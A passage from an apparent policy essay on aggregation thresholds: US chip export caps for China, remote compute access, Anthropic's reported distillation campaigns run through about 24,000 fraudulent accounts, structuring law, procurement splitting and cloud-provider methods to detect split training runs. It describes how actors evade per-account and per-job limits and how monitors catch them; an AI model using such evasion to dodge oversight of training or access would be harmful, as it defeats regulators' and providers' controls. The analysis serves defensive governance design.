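where E is the total TPP exported to China and Macau, and U is the total TPP shipped for American use since the model went on sale there. If American customers have received 400,000 chips of one model, China can receive up to 200,000. If the American total later reaches 600,000, another 100,000 can go to China. The preamble compares shipments of the product and the regulation compares TPP, but both give the same result when every chip is the same model with the same specifications.

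This limit pools all buyers in China and Macau, so splitting an order among them wouldn't increase the total allowed. It also doesn't reset each January. But the calculation includes past US sales, so if a model has already sold well in the United States for two years, China could receive a large quantity soon after the first licences. An annual cap would spread those exports out.

A company couldn't gain a new allowance by introducing a slightly different chip for China, because a chip with no American sales has an allowance of zero under this formula. The Bureau of Industry and Security also limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when it published the rule.

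It is less certain how the limit applies when several companies export the same chip. Suppose two distributors each ship China an amount equal to 40% of the American total. Each is below half, but together they have shipped 80%. The regulation refers to the total exported rather than the applicant's exports, so the better reading is that both distributors' shipments count. But a distributor may not know how much the other has shipped, so the chip's manufacturer or the Bureau would be better able to keep the total.

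Unlike the Diffusion Rule's fixed country caps, this limit rises in proportion to American demand. China can receive at most half a unit of each model for every unit sold in the United States, or a third of the two countries' combined total. That fits the Bureau's stated aim of preventing China's computing capacity from exceeding America's. The limit is less suited to keeping China below an absolute level of capability, because a Chinese cluster is no less powerful when the United States builds a larger one.

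The limit also doesn't cover chips that Chinese companies use outside China. Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that re-exports and transfers to China or Macau still face a presumption of denial. The same presumption applies to exports to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. A company might therefore get a licence for H200s in Shanghai but not for its data centre in Malaysia, though it could still try to rent chips from someone else.

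### Renting chips and using models online

Remote access gives a customer some of the benefits of chips or weights without any export of either. The Diffusion Rule placed no new restrictions on using a model through an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets a customer's software send requests to a model on the developer's computers. The Bureau of Industry and Security wanted foreign users to benefit from advanced models while the weights stayed in secure data centres.

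Customers who rented chips could use them to train a model and take the weights away. Buyers under the allied exception therefore had to promise not to rent companies from outside the allied group enough computing power to train a model above the weights threshold. The Bureau also told cloud companies to treat it as a warning sign if the American subsidiary of a company from outside the group rented chips to train such a model. The provider should then ask whether the customer planned to export the weights. Even if training and delivery both took place in the United States, the parent could receive the weights afterwards.

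This promise covered what each provider rented out. A customer that split a training run among several providers might stay below the threshold at each one, so somebody would have had to combine the providers' figures. Providers can do this only if they know who their customers are and can share that information.

Under the January 2026 policy, applicants must list the remote customers from China and seven other places, including Russia and Iran, who will use the exported chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security also requires companies that rent out the chips to prevent military users and other prohibited customers from using them. These companies may not transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone the applicant didn't disclose in the licence application, unless the Bureau authorises it.

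That last condition limits transfers of weights. Unlike the Diffusion Rule's control, it has no compute threshold and depends instead on which chips the developer used. It covers a model of any size trained on H200s exported under this policy, but not a more capable model trained on other chips. Splitting a training run wouldn't avoid the condition, because any weights trained on the exported chips are covered. Proving which chips produced a given set of weights would be difficult.

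### Distillation through thousands of accounts

Access through an API can also help a competitor train a model. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using its Claude models to improve their own. It reports more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China or to foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies, so its terms include a headquarters test much like the one in US chip controls.

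| Company accused | Exchanges, according to Anthropic | Evidence Anthropic gave for linking the accounts |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | More than 150,000 | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing and request metadata that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot AI | More than 3.4 million | Request metadata that matched public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | More than 13 million | Request metadata, technical infrastructure and timing that matched the company's public product plans |

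Metadata is information about a request, such as where it came from, rather than its content. Anthropic also compared internet addresses, and in some cases other companies told it they had seen the same activity on their platforms. Anthropic found the MiniMax campaign while it was still under way. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved almost half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

These figures come from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accused, supports tighter export controls, and published its conclusions rather than the account records. The links to named researchers and staff, if correct, would be stronger evidence than similar timing, which unrelated customers of the same reseller could produce. None of the three companies had responded publicly or answered media requests for comment when TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*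 appeared.

It is also unclear how much of the alleged conduct was illegal. Fortune (2026) described the accusation as one of breaking "corporate law", but Anthropic's statement refers to its terms of service and regional restrictions. Anthropic acknowledges that developers regularly distil their own models into smaller ones, but objects to competitors distilling its models without permission. No legal threshold made the 16 million exchanges unlawful by volume.

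### Why a limit per account would fail

The 16 million exchanges averaged about 670 for each of the 24,000 accounts. Some accounts had far more, since Anthropic attributed 3.4 million exchanges to Moonshot and only hundreds of accounts. But a busy programmer could also have several hundred exchanges with a model, so it is hard to tell much from one account's count.

If a developer allows L exchanges per account, a customer who wants Q exchanges needs at least Q / L accounts. With a limit of 1,000, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would have required 13,000 accounts. Lowering the limit to 500 would double that to 26,000, but it would also halve the number of exchanges each honest customer could make. The lower limit will often be a smaller burden for someone who can open accounts cheaply than for a customer who needs one account for ordinary work.

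Closing accounts doesn't solve the problem either. Anthropic found that new accounts replaced those it banned, and each replacement would start with a count of zero. One reseller's network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at the same time. A data threshold for each pair of sender and recipient has the same weakness, although setting up a company is usually harder than opening an account.

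### What a pooled count would need

A developer could instead add up the exchanges from all accounts that appear to belong to the same customer. If it investigated any customer with more than 1 million exchanges, MiniMax would have needed at least 13 groups of accounts that the developer couldn't connect with one another to get 13 million without an investigation. Thirteen is far fewer than 13,000, but each group would need its own payment methods and technical traces, and a single mistake could connect two of them.

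An incomplete pool could still catch a large campaign. If the developer linked only 60% of MiniMax's traffic, it would still count 7.8 million exchanges. But a threshold of 1 million would miss DeepSeek's 150,000 even if the developer linked every account. A threshold of 100,000 would catch DeepSeek, but also many ordinary companies whose employees or products use the model every day. The number of exchanges is a poor measure of what a competitor learns, because one long answer to a difficult problem may be more useful than a thousand short ones.

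The developer therefore also has to look at what the accounts are doing. Anthropic looked for large numbers of similar requests that were spread over many accounts and concentrated on a few valuable abilities. This pattern seems a better reason to investigate than volume alone, because a large business usually has more varied needs. But a company testing its own software may also send thousands of nearly identical requests, so the pattern isn't proof. A pooled total would be most useful as a reason to examine a group of accounts more closely and give the customer a chance to explain.

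Resellers make the pool harder to define. The network with more than 20,000 accounts mixed the alleged distillation traffic with requests from unrelated customers. Adding up all of the network's traffic would count those customers as part of the campaign, while treating every account separately would hide the campaign. The best pool would contain only the accounts serving one final customer, but the reseller may be the only company that knows who that customer is.

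The total also has to cover more than one seller. Customers can use Claude directly or through other companies' cloud platforms, and the networks Anthropic described used both. Anthropic has begun sharing technical signs of distillation with other AI developers, cloud companies and authorities. These signs help each company recognise suspicious accounts, but the companies can't calculate a common total unless they also share usage figures and agree on which accounts belong together. Doing so would give competitors information about one another's customers, most of whom have done nothing wrong.

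## Rules that forbid splitting, and what they catch

No pool or window covers every way to divide a transaction, so someone who knows the rule can plan transactions that fall outside it. Lawmakers can count more transactions toward the total, punish people who split a transaction in order to stay below the threshold, or forbid any split that has that effect. American banking law combines an automatic total with a ban based on purpose, while the EU's law on public contracts relies mainly on effect.

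To compare these designs, suppose a law requires a permit to send health records on more than 1,000 people to a foreign buyer. A data broker agrees to sell records on 1,800 people and delivers 900 on 1 March and 900 on 20 March. Its sales manager wrote in an email that two deliveries would avoid the permit. In the same weeks, a hospital sends records on 900 patients from a heart study to the same buyer, then records on 900 others from a cancer study that finished later. Nobody at the hospital has thought about the threshold. If the threshold applies to each delivery separately, neither sender needs a permit.

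### An automatic total

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1010.313 Aggregation* requires a US bank to treat several cash transactions as one when it decides whether to file a cash report. The rule applies if the bank knows that the transactions are by or for the same person and total more than $10,000 in one business day. The bank counts transactions at all its domestic branches and treats a weekend deposit as made on the next business day. It totals cash in and cash out separately, so a customer who deposits $6,000 and withdraws $6,000 on the same day doesn't trigger a report.

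A regulator who accuses a bank of failing to file a report has to prove the amounts, the day, the customer and the bank's knowledge, but not the customer's reasons. The knowledge condition protects a bank that had no way to connect two visits, but it could reward a bank for not looking. The equivalent rule for casinos, the Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 1021.313 Aggregation*, reduces this problem by treating a casino as knowing whatever its employees learn in their work, including from its books and logs. A law on computing power could likewise treat a cloud company as knowing what is in its billing records.

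A customer can stay below the daily reporting threshold by spreading transactions over several days or across several banks, since each bank counts only its own transactions. *31 C.F.R. Appendix A to Part 103* includes a 1988 ruling that a bank didn't have to file a currency report on a customer's daily purchases of cashier's checks because no single day's purchases exceeded $10,000.

The rule also covers honest people, such as a shopkeeper who makes two large deposits on a busy day. This does little harm, because the bank files a form and the shopkeeper has broken no law. The same rule would be much harder to defend if crossing the threshold led to a fine.

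Neither the broker nor the hospital would need a permit under a one-day window, but under a 30-day window both would need one before their second delivery, whatever their reasons. The broker could still avoid needing one by waiting until April.

### A ban based on purpose

In the mid-1980s, US courts disagreed about whether customers who split cash transactions to avoid a report were committing a crime. Congress settled the question in 1986 by creating the offence of structuring. The U.S. Code's *Structuring transactions to evade reporting requirement prohibited* now forbids anyone to structure a transaction, help to structure one or attempt to do so "for the purpose of evading the reporting requirements". The maximum penalty is five years in prison, or ten if the offender breaks another federal law at the same time or the offence is part of a pattern of illegal activity involving more than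 $100,000 in 12 months.

The best-known case is *Ratzlaf v. United States* (1994). According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, Waldemar Ratzlaf lost $160,000 at blackjack in October 1988 and returned to the Nevada casino a week later with $100,000 in cash. Staff told him that they would have to report a cash payment of more than $10,000 but could accept a cashier's check. He went with a casino employee to nearby banks, where he learned that banks had to file the same reports. He then bought cashier's checks, each for less than $10,000 and from a different bank.

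A jury convicted Ratzlaf. He admitted that he had wanted to avoid the reports, but argued that prosecutors also had to prove he knew that splitting the money was illegal. The Supreme Court agreed, five to four. At the time, the criminal penalty applied only to a person "willfully violating" the ban, and Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote for the majority that "willfully" would add nothing if intending to avoid the report were enough.

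She also pointed out that people may split cash transactions for reasons that aren't sinister. A shop owner might deposit $9,500 twice a week to reduce the risk of a tax audit. Someone else might fear that a report would attract burglars, or want to hide money from a former spouse. A taxpayer could lawfully give someone $10,000 on 31 December and another $10,000 the next day to stay within the annual limit for gifts.

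In his dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun rejected the comparison with tax. Some tax thresholds exist to influence behaviour, so avoiding a tax needn't defeat the law's purpose, but a customer who prevents a cash report deprives the government of all the information it wanted. Blackmun's argument fits AI thresholds that trigger a notification, because a developer who splits a training run to avoid notifying the regulator also defeats the rule's purpose.

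Blackmun also warned that the decision would make most prosecutions difficult or impossible. The U.S. Department of Justice's *2033. Structuring*, an archived section of its manual for prosecutors, supports him at least for the cases then under way. Many of them failed because agents hadn't gathered evidence that the defendants knew about the ban. Congress removed the wilfulness requirement in September 1994, eight months after the decision. Since then, prosecutors have had to prove that the defendant acted to evade the report, but not that he knew splitting was a crime.

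Under this test, the broker is guilty however far apart its deliveries are, and the hospital is not. But the prosecutor bears the whole burden of proof, so a careful splitter who writes nothing down may escape conviction. Without the email, the evidence against the broker would be an agreement for 1,800 records and two deliveries of 900. The hospital also made two deliveries of 900, so the case would depend on the agreement and on whether the broker had another explanation for splitting the delivery.

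The amended offence may also cover people many would call honest. Before the Supreme Court, the government's lawyers accepted that the shop owner in Ginsburg's example could be prosecuted under their reading, which Congress later adopted. Blackmun doubted this, because he thought that someone with legitimate business reasons for frequent deposits wasn't evading anything. But the shop owner chose $9,500 to avoid the report.

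Another banking rule combines the two designs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, cash carried or sent across the US border must be reported if it totals more than $10,000 in one calendar day, or over any number of days if the purpose is to evade the report. Honest travellers therefore need to track only each day's total, but someone who spreads the money over a month to avoid the report must still file it.

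### A ban based on effect

Public authorities in the EU must follow common rules on competition when they award contracts above certain values. Article 5(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2014/24/EU* (2014) forbids an authority to split a purchase with the effect of keeping it outside those rules, unless objective reasons justify the split. It also forbids an authority to choose a valuation method with the intention of avoiding the rules.

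A company that wanted to bid for the contract could challenge the division. It would have to show that the parts belonged to one purchase and that dividing them kept the purchase below the threshold, but it wouldn't need direct evidence of intent, such as an email. On the natural reading, the authority would then have to justify the division. According to the directive's preamble, a school's purchases may be counted separately if it makes its own buying decisions and pays from its own budget. A city that merely lets several departments place parts of the same order doesn't have that reason for counting them separately.

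Dividing a contract is often legitimate. Article 46 of the European Parliament and Council's procurement rules lets authorities award a contract in separate lots, and an authority that keeps a contract whole generally has to give its main reasons. Separate lots may help smaller companies to bid, but the authority must normally add up the value of all the lots to decide whether the rules apply, so dividing the contract this way doesn't lower the total.

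The effect test is weakest when nobody can establish what the whole purchase was. If a city resurfaces a few streets every year, each year's work could be a separate purchase or part of one long programme. The test can also catch an official who divided an order for convenience without checking the threshold, because good faith alone isn't an objective reason for dividing it.

In the example, the broker had agreed to sell records on 1,800 people, so dividing the delivery would have had the forbidden effect even without the email. The hospital could cite two studies that ended at different times. The table adds some variations.

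| Facts | Automatic total over 30 days | Purpose test | Effect test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broker, with the email | Permit needed | Violation | Violation |
| Broker, without the email | Permit needed | Hard to prove | Violation unless it has an objective reason |
| Broker, with the email, second delivery on 10 April | No permit needed | Violation | Violation |
| Hospital with two separate studies | Permit needed | No violation | No violation if it can show that the studies were separate |
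| Broker sends 900 records and cancels the rest | No permit needed | No violation if the test requires a total above the threshold | No violation |

### Linking companies and looking back

All these designs depend on knowing whose transactions belong together. Ownership is the easiest link to check because a share register contains exact figures, but lawmakers have to choose what percentage counts. If the test is owning more than half of a company, no company can belong to two groups, because only one shareholder can own that much. But if two partners own exactly 50% each, neither would meet it.

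If the law counted every shareholder with at least 25% of a company, up to four unrelated shareholders could qualify. For example, four competing laboratories that each owned a quarter of a joint research company might all have to include its training runs in their own totals. If the law also merged all linked companies into one pool, the four laboratories would share a single allowance.

A test of control covers companies that run another business without owning most of it, for example through voting rights, a contract or the power to appoint its directors. It is harder to apply than a test of ownership, because someone has to read the agreements and judge who really makes the decisions. A reasonable rule would presume control when a company owns more than half of the business, and let the regulator prove it below that level.

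Neither test covers a helper with no corporate link. A few weeks after his first visits to the banks, Ratzlaf gave cash to three other people to buy more checks. They weren't his affiliates, but the banking rule also counts transactions made on behalf of another person if the bank knows about the arrangement. An AI rule needs similar wording to cover a company that buys data or trains part of a model with someone else's money and on their instructions.

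A look-back period lets investigators examine older transactions once they have a reason to suspect splitting. Unlike transactions within a window, these don't count automatically toward the threshold. A law could use a 30-day window for everyone and a three-year look-back for investigations. Honest senders would have to keep records for three years but add up only 30 days of transactions at a time, and investigators could still examine the broker's April delivery.

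Someone who sees a suspicious pattern often can't know the reason for it. The bank in the 1988 ruling could still report its suspicion without knowing the reason. This division of work is sensible because a teller can describe what the customer did and leave investigators to find out why.

A regulator may also have the power to apply the rules to cases below the threshold. The U.S. Code lets the Treasury order businesses in a particular area to report transactions at or above an amount it chooses, including to prevent evasion. The European Commission can designate an AI model as a systemic risk even if it falls below the compute threshold. Neither power requires proof of wrongdoing. But designation usually comes after the regulator notices a problem, so it can stop further transfers of a dataset but doesn't recover the parts already sent.

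### Contracts just below the limit

To study how public officials respond to thresholds, economists look for contracts that cluster just below a limit. In *Manipulation of Procurement Contracts*, Palguta and Pertold (2017) examined a Czech reform that let public bodies choose in advance which companies could compete for contracts below new limits. After the reform, construction and service contracts clustered just under those limits, as did goods contracts to a lesser degree. The probability that a manipulated contract went to a company that could hide its owners rose threefold.

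Prices may cluster at certain values for ordinary reasons, such as a preference for round numbers. An earlier version of the study, Palguta and Pertold's *Manipulation and Active Waste in Public Procurement*, explains that the comparison of contract values before and after the reform removes patterns that were there all along. If 1,000 contracts had 100 in the band just below the limit before the reform and 160 afterwards, the estimate would be

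160 − 100 = 60 extra contracts

In this invented example, 60 of the 160 contracts in the band (37.5%) are there because of the limit, and the other 100 would have been there anyway, assuming nothing else changed the distribution at the same time. Bunching therefore can't prove intent in a particular case, because a contract picked at random from the band is more likely to be innocent than manipulated.

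Even the extra contracts may not be splits. An official might have reduced the size of a project or written down a lower estimate. Palguta's *Nonlinear Incentive Schemes and Corruption in Public Procurement* used Czech data from 2005 to 2010 and found sharp jumps in the values that officials had anticipated for their contracts. Officials can easily change an anticipated value without dividing any work. Looking for bunching also misses some splits. If an official divides a contract worth 1.5 times the limit into two equal parts, each is worth 0.75 times the limit, which is too far below it to stand out.

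The motive may not be corrupt either. In *Procurement with Manipulation*, Coviello, Guglielmo and colleagues found substantial bunching in Italian public works contracts, but only where appointed rather than elected officials led the administration. They note that rules limiting officials' discretion may prevent misuse of public money but also hinder good administration. An official who stays below a limit may want to favour a friend or to repair a school roof before winter. The Czech finding on hidden owners makes favouritism more plausible there, because a need for speed wouldn't obviously lead officials to choose companies with anonymous owners.

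A regulator can therefore use bunching to decide where to send auditors, or to judge whether a threshold is changing behaviour. Both uses require many comparable transactions. There may be enough dataset transfers, but the handful of companies that train frontier models complete so few large runs that a cluster below 10²⁶ operations would be weak evidence that the threshold is changing behaviour.

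### Arms sales below the notification threshold

The US State Department must notify Congress before it approves large arms transfers. For most countries outside NATO, the threshold is $14 million for major defence equipment and $50 million for other items. In 2019, members of Congress blocked several sales to Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, partly because of civilian deaths in Yemen. The State Department Office of Inspector General's *Review of the Department of State's Role in Arms Transfers* (2020) found that the Department had approved 4,221 transfers below these thresholds involving the two countries since January 2017, worth an estimated $11.2 billion in total.

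That was more than the $8.1 billion in 22 large transfers that the Secretary of State approved in May 2019 by declaring an emergency. Some of the small transfers contained parts for precision-guided munitions, which members of Congress had objected to in larger sales. In 2018 and 2019 a senior official told the Secretary that the Department intended to approve more such small transfers despite the objections.

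WorldECR (2020), a trade publication on export controls, described this as selling the munitions in parts so that each transfer stayed below the threshold. The published review contains no finding that anyone split sales for that purpose. The transfers it covered averaged about $2.7 million, well below even the lower threshold, which would be unsurprising if most were routine orders for spare parts. That average doesn't rule out a group of large orders that someone divided on purpose, and only the individual records could show whether this happened.

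The Department agreed with the finding and replied that the law allowed it to approve these transfers. It said it had never adjusted its approvals to match informal objections from Congress. The Office of Inspector General also found the approvals consistent with the law, which didn't require notification below the thresholds. The case offers little evidence of splitting, but it strongly suggests that a threshold for individual transactions can leave a very large total outside legislative review. A threshold on each country's annual total would have brought these transfers to Congress's attention without anyone having to prove why they were small.

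### The case for an automatic total with a purpose test in reserve

These examples support the following argument for rules on AI.

1. The danger depends on the total and not on anyone's reason for dividing it.
2. Companies can record quantities, dates and recipients, whereas outsiders often can't prove a purpose.
3. Any practical aggregation rule leaves some transactions outside its pool or window.
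4. Some people will use those gaps if crossing the threshold is costly.
5. A purpose test can cover deliberate use of the gaps without punishing people who had other reasons.

Lawmakers should therefore add transactions together automatically and forbid deliberate attempts to avoid the total.

The claim about danger holds for datasets that a buyer can combine and for successive stages of training the same model, but not for unrelated training runs. Two separate models trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each are not equivalent to one trained with 1.2 × 10²⁶, so operations should be totaled for each model rather than across everything a company trains.

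Ratzlaf's case supports the claim that intent is hard to prove. He knew about the reports and divided the money to prevent them, but the Supreme Court overturned his conviction because the jury had not been required to find that he knew this was illegal. Quantities are easier to prove, at least for a company's own transactions.

The evidence that people will exploit gaps in these rules comes from cash transactions and public contracts, and AI developers may behave differently. Similar behaviour seems likely with data files, which are as easy to divide as cash. Training runs are harder to divide, but the companies that can divide them have more money and better lawyers than most bank customers.

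To spare honest people, lawmakers should apply the purpose test only when the combined transactions exceed the threshold. The US Senate committee that considered the structuring offence took this approach. Someone who divided $2,000 into four payments of $500 would not be liable, because a single payment of $2,000 wouldn't have required a report. Under the same condition, the broker could send 900 records and cancel the rest without fear of prosecution, even if it did so to avoid needing the permit.

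An effect test could also fill the gaps, and effect would be easier to prove than purpose. But the test requires an identifiable whole, such as the broker's agreement for 1,800 records, and a research programme that grows from year to year may not have one. Effect would be a fair basis for requiring a permit for later deliveries, because a mistake would mean only some extra paperwork for an honest sender. Purpose is the safer test for imposing prison sentences and large fines.

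### Objections

**Legal certainty.** In *Ratzlaf*, the U.S. Supreme Court cited the principle that criminal laws should give people fair warning of what they forbid. An automatic total does this well if the sender can see every transaction that counts toward it. A purpose test is less predictable because a company may have several reasons for the timing of a delivery. Regulators could reduce the uncertainty by publishing examples and answering questions about planned transactions in advance. Congress accepted some uncertainty in 1994 when it removed the requirement that defendants know splitting is illegal. For complicated new rules on AI, lawmakers could require that knowledge for criminal penalties but not for civil ones. Prosecutors would lose some cases, but the regulator could still enforce the permit requirement.

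**Privacy.** An aggregate threshold requires someone to keep a running total, and counting different people requires a list of whose data a company has sent. Companies could keep that list themselves and give the regulator only the total until it reached the threshold. A purpose test is also intrusive, because investigators may have to read private messages, though only in suspicious cases. Neither design justifies collecting everyone's records centrally in case a company is splitting its transfers.

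A small developer far below the threshold may still have to keep a tally. To ease this burden, lawmakers could exempt transactions smaller than 1% of the threshold, so that reaching it through exempt transactions would take more than 100 of them. Coordinating that many separate pieces of a frontier training run would be difficult and conspicuous, but a short program could send that many small data files easily and without drawing attention. The exemption therefore makes sense for training compute but would badly weaken a limit on datasets. For data, free software that keeps the tally would be a better way to help small companies.

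**Research collaborations.** Suppose ten universities each send the same foreign institute records on 200 patients for a joint study. Nobody has split a transfer, but the institute receives records on 2,000 people. A rule that adds up everything a recipient receives would require a permit, while a rule that applies only to deliberate splitting would not. If the permit takes months, the universities might abandon the study or leave the foreign partner out, which is a strong objection to requiring one. That is a weaker reason not to count the records together, because a thief who broke into the institute's computers would obtain all 2,000. A single permit for the whole project, obtained before the first transfer, would keep the combined count and replace ten applications with one. If another university joined later, the project would need a new permit only if the added patients took it beyond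 the approved total.

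## Who can detect a split, and how

An aggregation rule works only if someone can see all the parts. Suppose a developer trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations on chips rented from four cloud companies, using 3 × 10²⁵ at each. Each company can truthfully report that the customer stayed below a threshold of 10²⁶. The developer knows the total but has a reason to hide it. A regulator who doesn't want to rely on the developer's word has to combine the companies' records or look for evidence on the chips.

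### Cloud companies as intermediaries

Heim and colleagues proposed in 2024 that governments use cloud companies as go-betweens, as they already use banks and airlines. An airline checks passengers' identities, keeps records and refuses to carry people the law excludes. A cloud company could do the same for customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. A regulator would have to deal with only the few companies that rent out computing power on that scale, each of which serves several developers.

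These companies already collect much of the evidence, mostly to send out bills and keep their equipment running.

| Information | What it can show | How easily a customer can falsify it |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details, internet addresses | Who the customer is | Fairly easily |
| Number of chips rented, and for how long | The most computing the customer can have done | Hardly at all |
| Power use and network traffic | The likely type of job | With difficulty, and training becomes less efficient |
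| Code and data | Exactly what the customer ran | Providers normally can't see this |

The quantity is hard to fake, much harder than the identity. This is a problem for an aggregation rule, because someone who splits a training run can leave every quantity accurate and hide only that the parts belong together.

If a customer's chips couldn't have reached the threshold even at peak speed for the whole rental, the provider can rule out a crossing without knowing anything about the job. If they could have, the customer may have trained one large model, trained several small ones or answered questions from millions of users. Researchers have built software that tells AI jobs apart with about 95% accuracy, but they mostly tested it on jobs they had run themselves. Heim and colleagues warn that even a 5% error rate may be too high if each mistake could lead to a report to the regulator.

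### Combining several providers' records

A provider can add up a customer's work across its own data centres fairly easily, but it has no access to other providers' records. Heim and colleagues suggest recording the speed of the work as well as the total number of operations. A customer who rents 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 30 days performs about a third of 10²⁶ operations, but at a speed that would reach 10²⁶ in 90 days. The provider could ask whether the customer plans to continue elsewhere. This helps less if several providers run parts of the job at the same time, because each can measure only the speed of its own part.

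To calculate the total, providers would have to agree on which jobs to report, how to count operations, and how to identify customers. Seferis and Fist suggest code numbers instead of legal names, which would protect privacy. But if each provider invented its own codes, nobody could match them, so one office would have to issue the codes and record which companies are affiliates.

If providers shared reports with each other, they could also learn which of their rivals' customers are about to start a large project, and regular exchanges of such information could breach competition law. A central office could instead receive the reports and contact providers only when a combined total looked suspicious. The office would hold very sensitive records, but fewer people would see them than if every provider received every report.

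Combining records across borders would be harder. Heim and colleagues note that the EU's highest court has twice struck down arrangements for sending Europeans' personal data to the United States. They suggest that American providers could report on a customer in an allied country to that country's government, which would then share some information with the US government. Developers could also move their work to countries that require no reports, so a purely national scheme is easiest to escape for the customers with the most reason to leave.

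Some of the largest developers own their data centres or have close financial ties to their provider. The provider then gains from the developer's success and has less reason to report the developer. Heim and colleagues recommend extra outside scrutiny in these cases. But if a developer does everything in its own data centres, one company holds all the records, so an auditor with full access wouldn't need to combine reports from competitors.

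### Customer identification in the United States

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed rules requiring American cloud companies and their foreign resellers to verify the identities of foreign customers. According to the law firm Baker Botts, they would also have had to tell the government when foreigners trained large models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The proposal was meant to implement parts of the 2023 executive order that President Trump later revoked. The AGORA database of AI policy documents lists it as proposed but not enacted (*AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, 2024).

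The government has since imposed customer checks through its export controls on chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's January 2026 policy on chip sales to China and Macau includes rigorous screening of remote users, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie.

A broader rule took effect on 19 November 2026. In its announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2026) said the rule should stop companies from getting around chip restrictions by renting computing power in third countries. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) reports that the rule also formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS had stopped enforcing in 2025.

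The new rule contains an aggregate threshold. A supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million TPP (total processing performance) to a company headquartered in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo (Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). The rule also covers companies whose ultimate parent is based in such a country (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026).

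The threshold of 12 million TPP equals about 750 chips at 16,000 TPP each. At the rate Heim and colleagues estimated, those chips would take almost 20 years to complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, so the threshold is low compared with frontier training. It applies to the computing power a data centre provides, not a total over time, so there is no annual count to reset. Data centres that share resources or balance work between them count as one, so an operator cannot get a new allowance by dividing its site in two.

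Suppliers have to ask foreign data centres whether they serve restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Katten notes that if a data centre won't provide the information, the Bureau presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. A supplier therefore gains nothing by not asking, but complying could be expensive. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects suppliers and operators to need information about their customers' customers, which existing contracts may not entitle them to.

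The rule apparently counts unrelated data centres separately, so a restricted company that rents from several independent operators might have a separate allowance at each. Neither this rule nor the 2024 proposal is designed to identify American customers of American data centres. If a US developer divided a training run among four domestic providers, neither measure would link the four providers' records.

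### Sorting and adding up jobs

Seferis and Fist propose a method for finding split training runs in cloud companies' records. They make five assumptions:

1. Fewer than ten cloud companies can run frontier training.
2. These companies can measure each job without reading the customer's code or data.
3. They can verify who their customers are.
4. They can report large jobs and the customers behind them to one another or to a central body.
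5. Developers want to finish training within about 18 months. A typical run takes about 100 days.

The fourth is the weakest. Seferis and Fist acknowledge that such reporting only partly exists. They consider the main obstacle political, because the United States, the EU and China would have to cooperate, but they think providers might begin sharing information voluntarily.

The provider first checks each job against limits on total operations, speed and the network capacity between the computers doing the work.

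| Class | Which jobs belong to it |
|---|---|
| Training | The customer says it is training, or the job reaches all three limits |
| Potentially training | The job reaches one or two of the limits |
| Non-training | The job reaches none of them |

The provider then adds up the customer's jobs that are or might be training. For jobs that run one after another, it adds the operations and divides by the total time to get the average speed. For example, three successive jobs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶. For jobs that run at the same time, it first checks how much data they exchange, because clusters training the same model normally have to keep exchanging updates. If they exchange more than a set amount, it adds their operations too. Finally, it combines both types, in case a customer runs several clusters in parallel and then continues on others.

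If a total reaches the legal threshold, or the combined speed exceeds a separate limit, the provider marks the customer for inspection. Reaching either limit doesn't prove a violation, because three successive jobs may have trained three unrelated models, each lawfully below the threshold. The customer could resolve the question by showing that each job started from new weights.

The published procedure takes as input only jobs that are running or that the customer has already submitted. A provider would also have to keep records of finished jobs, or it would lose track of the first jobs in a sequence before the last one began. The regulator would have to decide how long providers keep these records. Since training compute has no natural time limit, the records should be kept for at least as long as developers might continue training from the same weights.

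### The screening level and the speed limit

Seferis and Fist suggest a limit of 10²⁴ total operations for the first step of screening when the legal threshold is 10²⁶. If the provider looked only at jobs above 10²⁶, two jobs of 6 × 10²⁵ would both escape the screen and nobody would add them together. With a limit of 10²⁴, a developer would need more than 100 jobs to keep every part of a 10²⁶ run below it. Some of those jobs would still attract attention because of their speed or network capacity.

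The lower limit also covers many more honest customers. Heim and colleagues estimate that about 600 H100 chips could perform 10²⁴ operations in 90 days. Seferis and Fist prefer unnecessary inspections to missed training runs, and expect few companies to be affected because frontier training is expensive. Their argument is fair for the legal threshold, but a customer with 600 chips is far below it. For the smallest of these jobs, a short declaration from the customer would be a more proportionate first check than an inspection.

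They also want to set the speed limit so low that nobody below it could train a frontier model in less than three or four years. Three years is about 9.5 × 10⁷ seconds, so for a run of 10²⁶ operations the limit is

10²⁶ / (9.5 × 10⁷) ≈ 1.05 × 10¹⁸ operations per second

or roughly 10¹⁸. A four-year limit would be about 8 × 10¹⁷. A developer could still finish the run by going more slowly, but Seferis and Fist consider that safe enough, because by then the most advanced models would be well ahead and regulators would have had time to react.

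At the rate Heim and colleagues estimated, 10¹⁸ operations per second takes about 5,000 H100 chips. A customer who rented that many for a single day would reach the speed limit but perform only about 9 × 10²² operations, less than a thousandth of the legal threshold. The provider should ask customers who reach the speed limit about their plans, and inspect only when the answers don't match the records.

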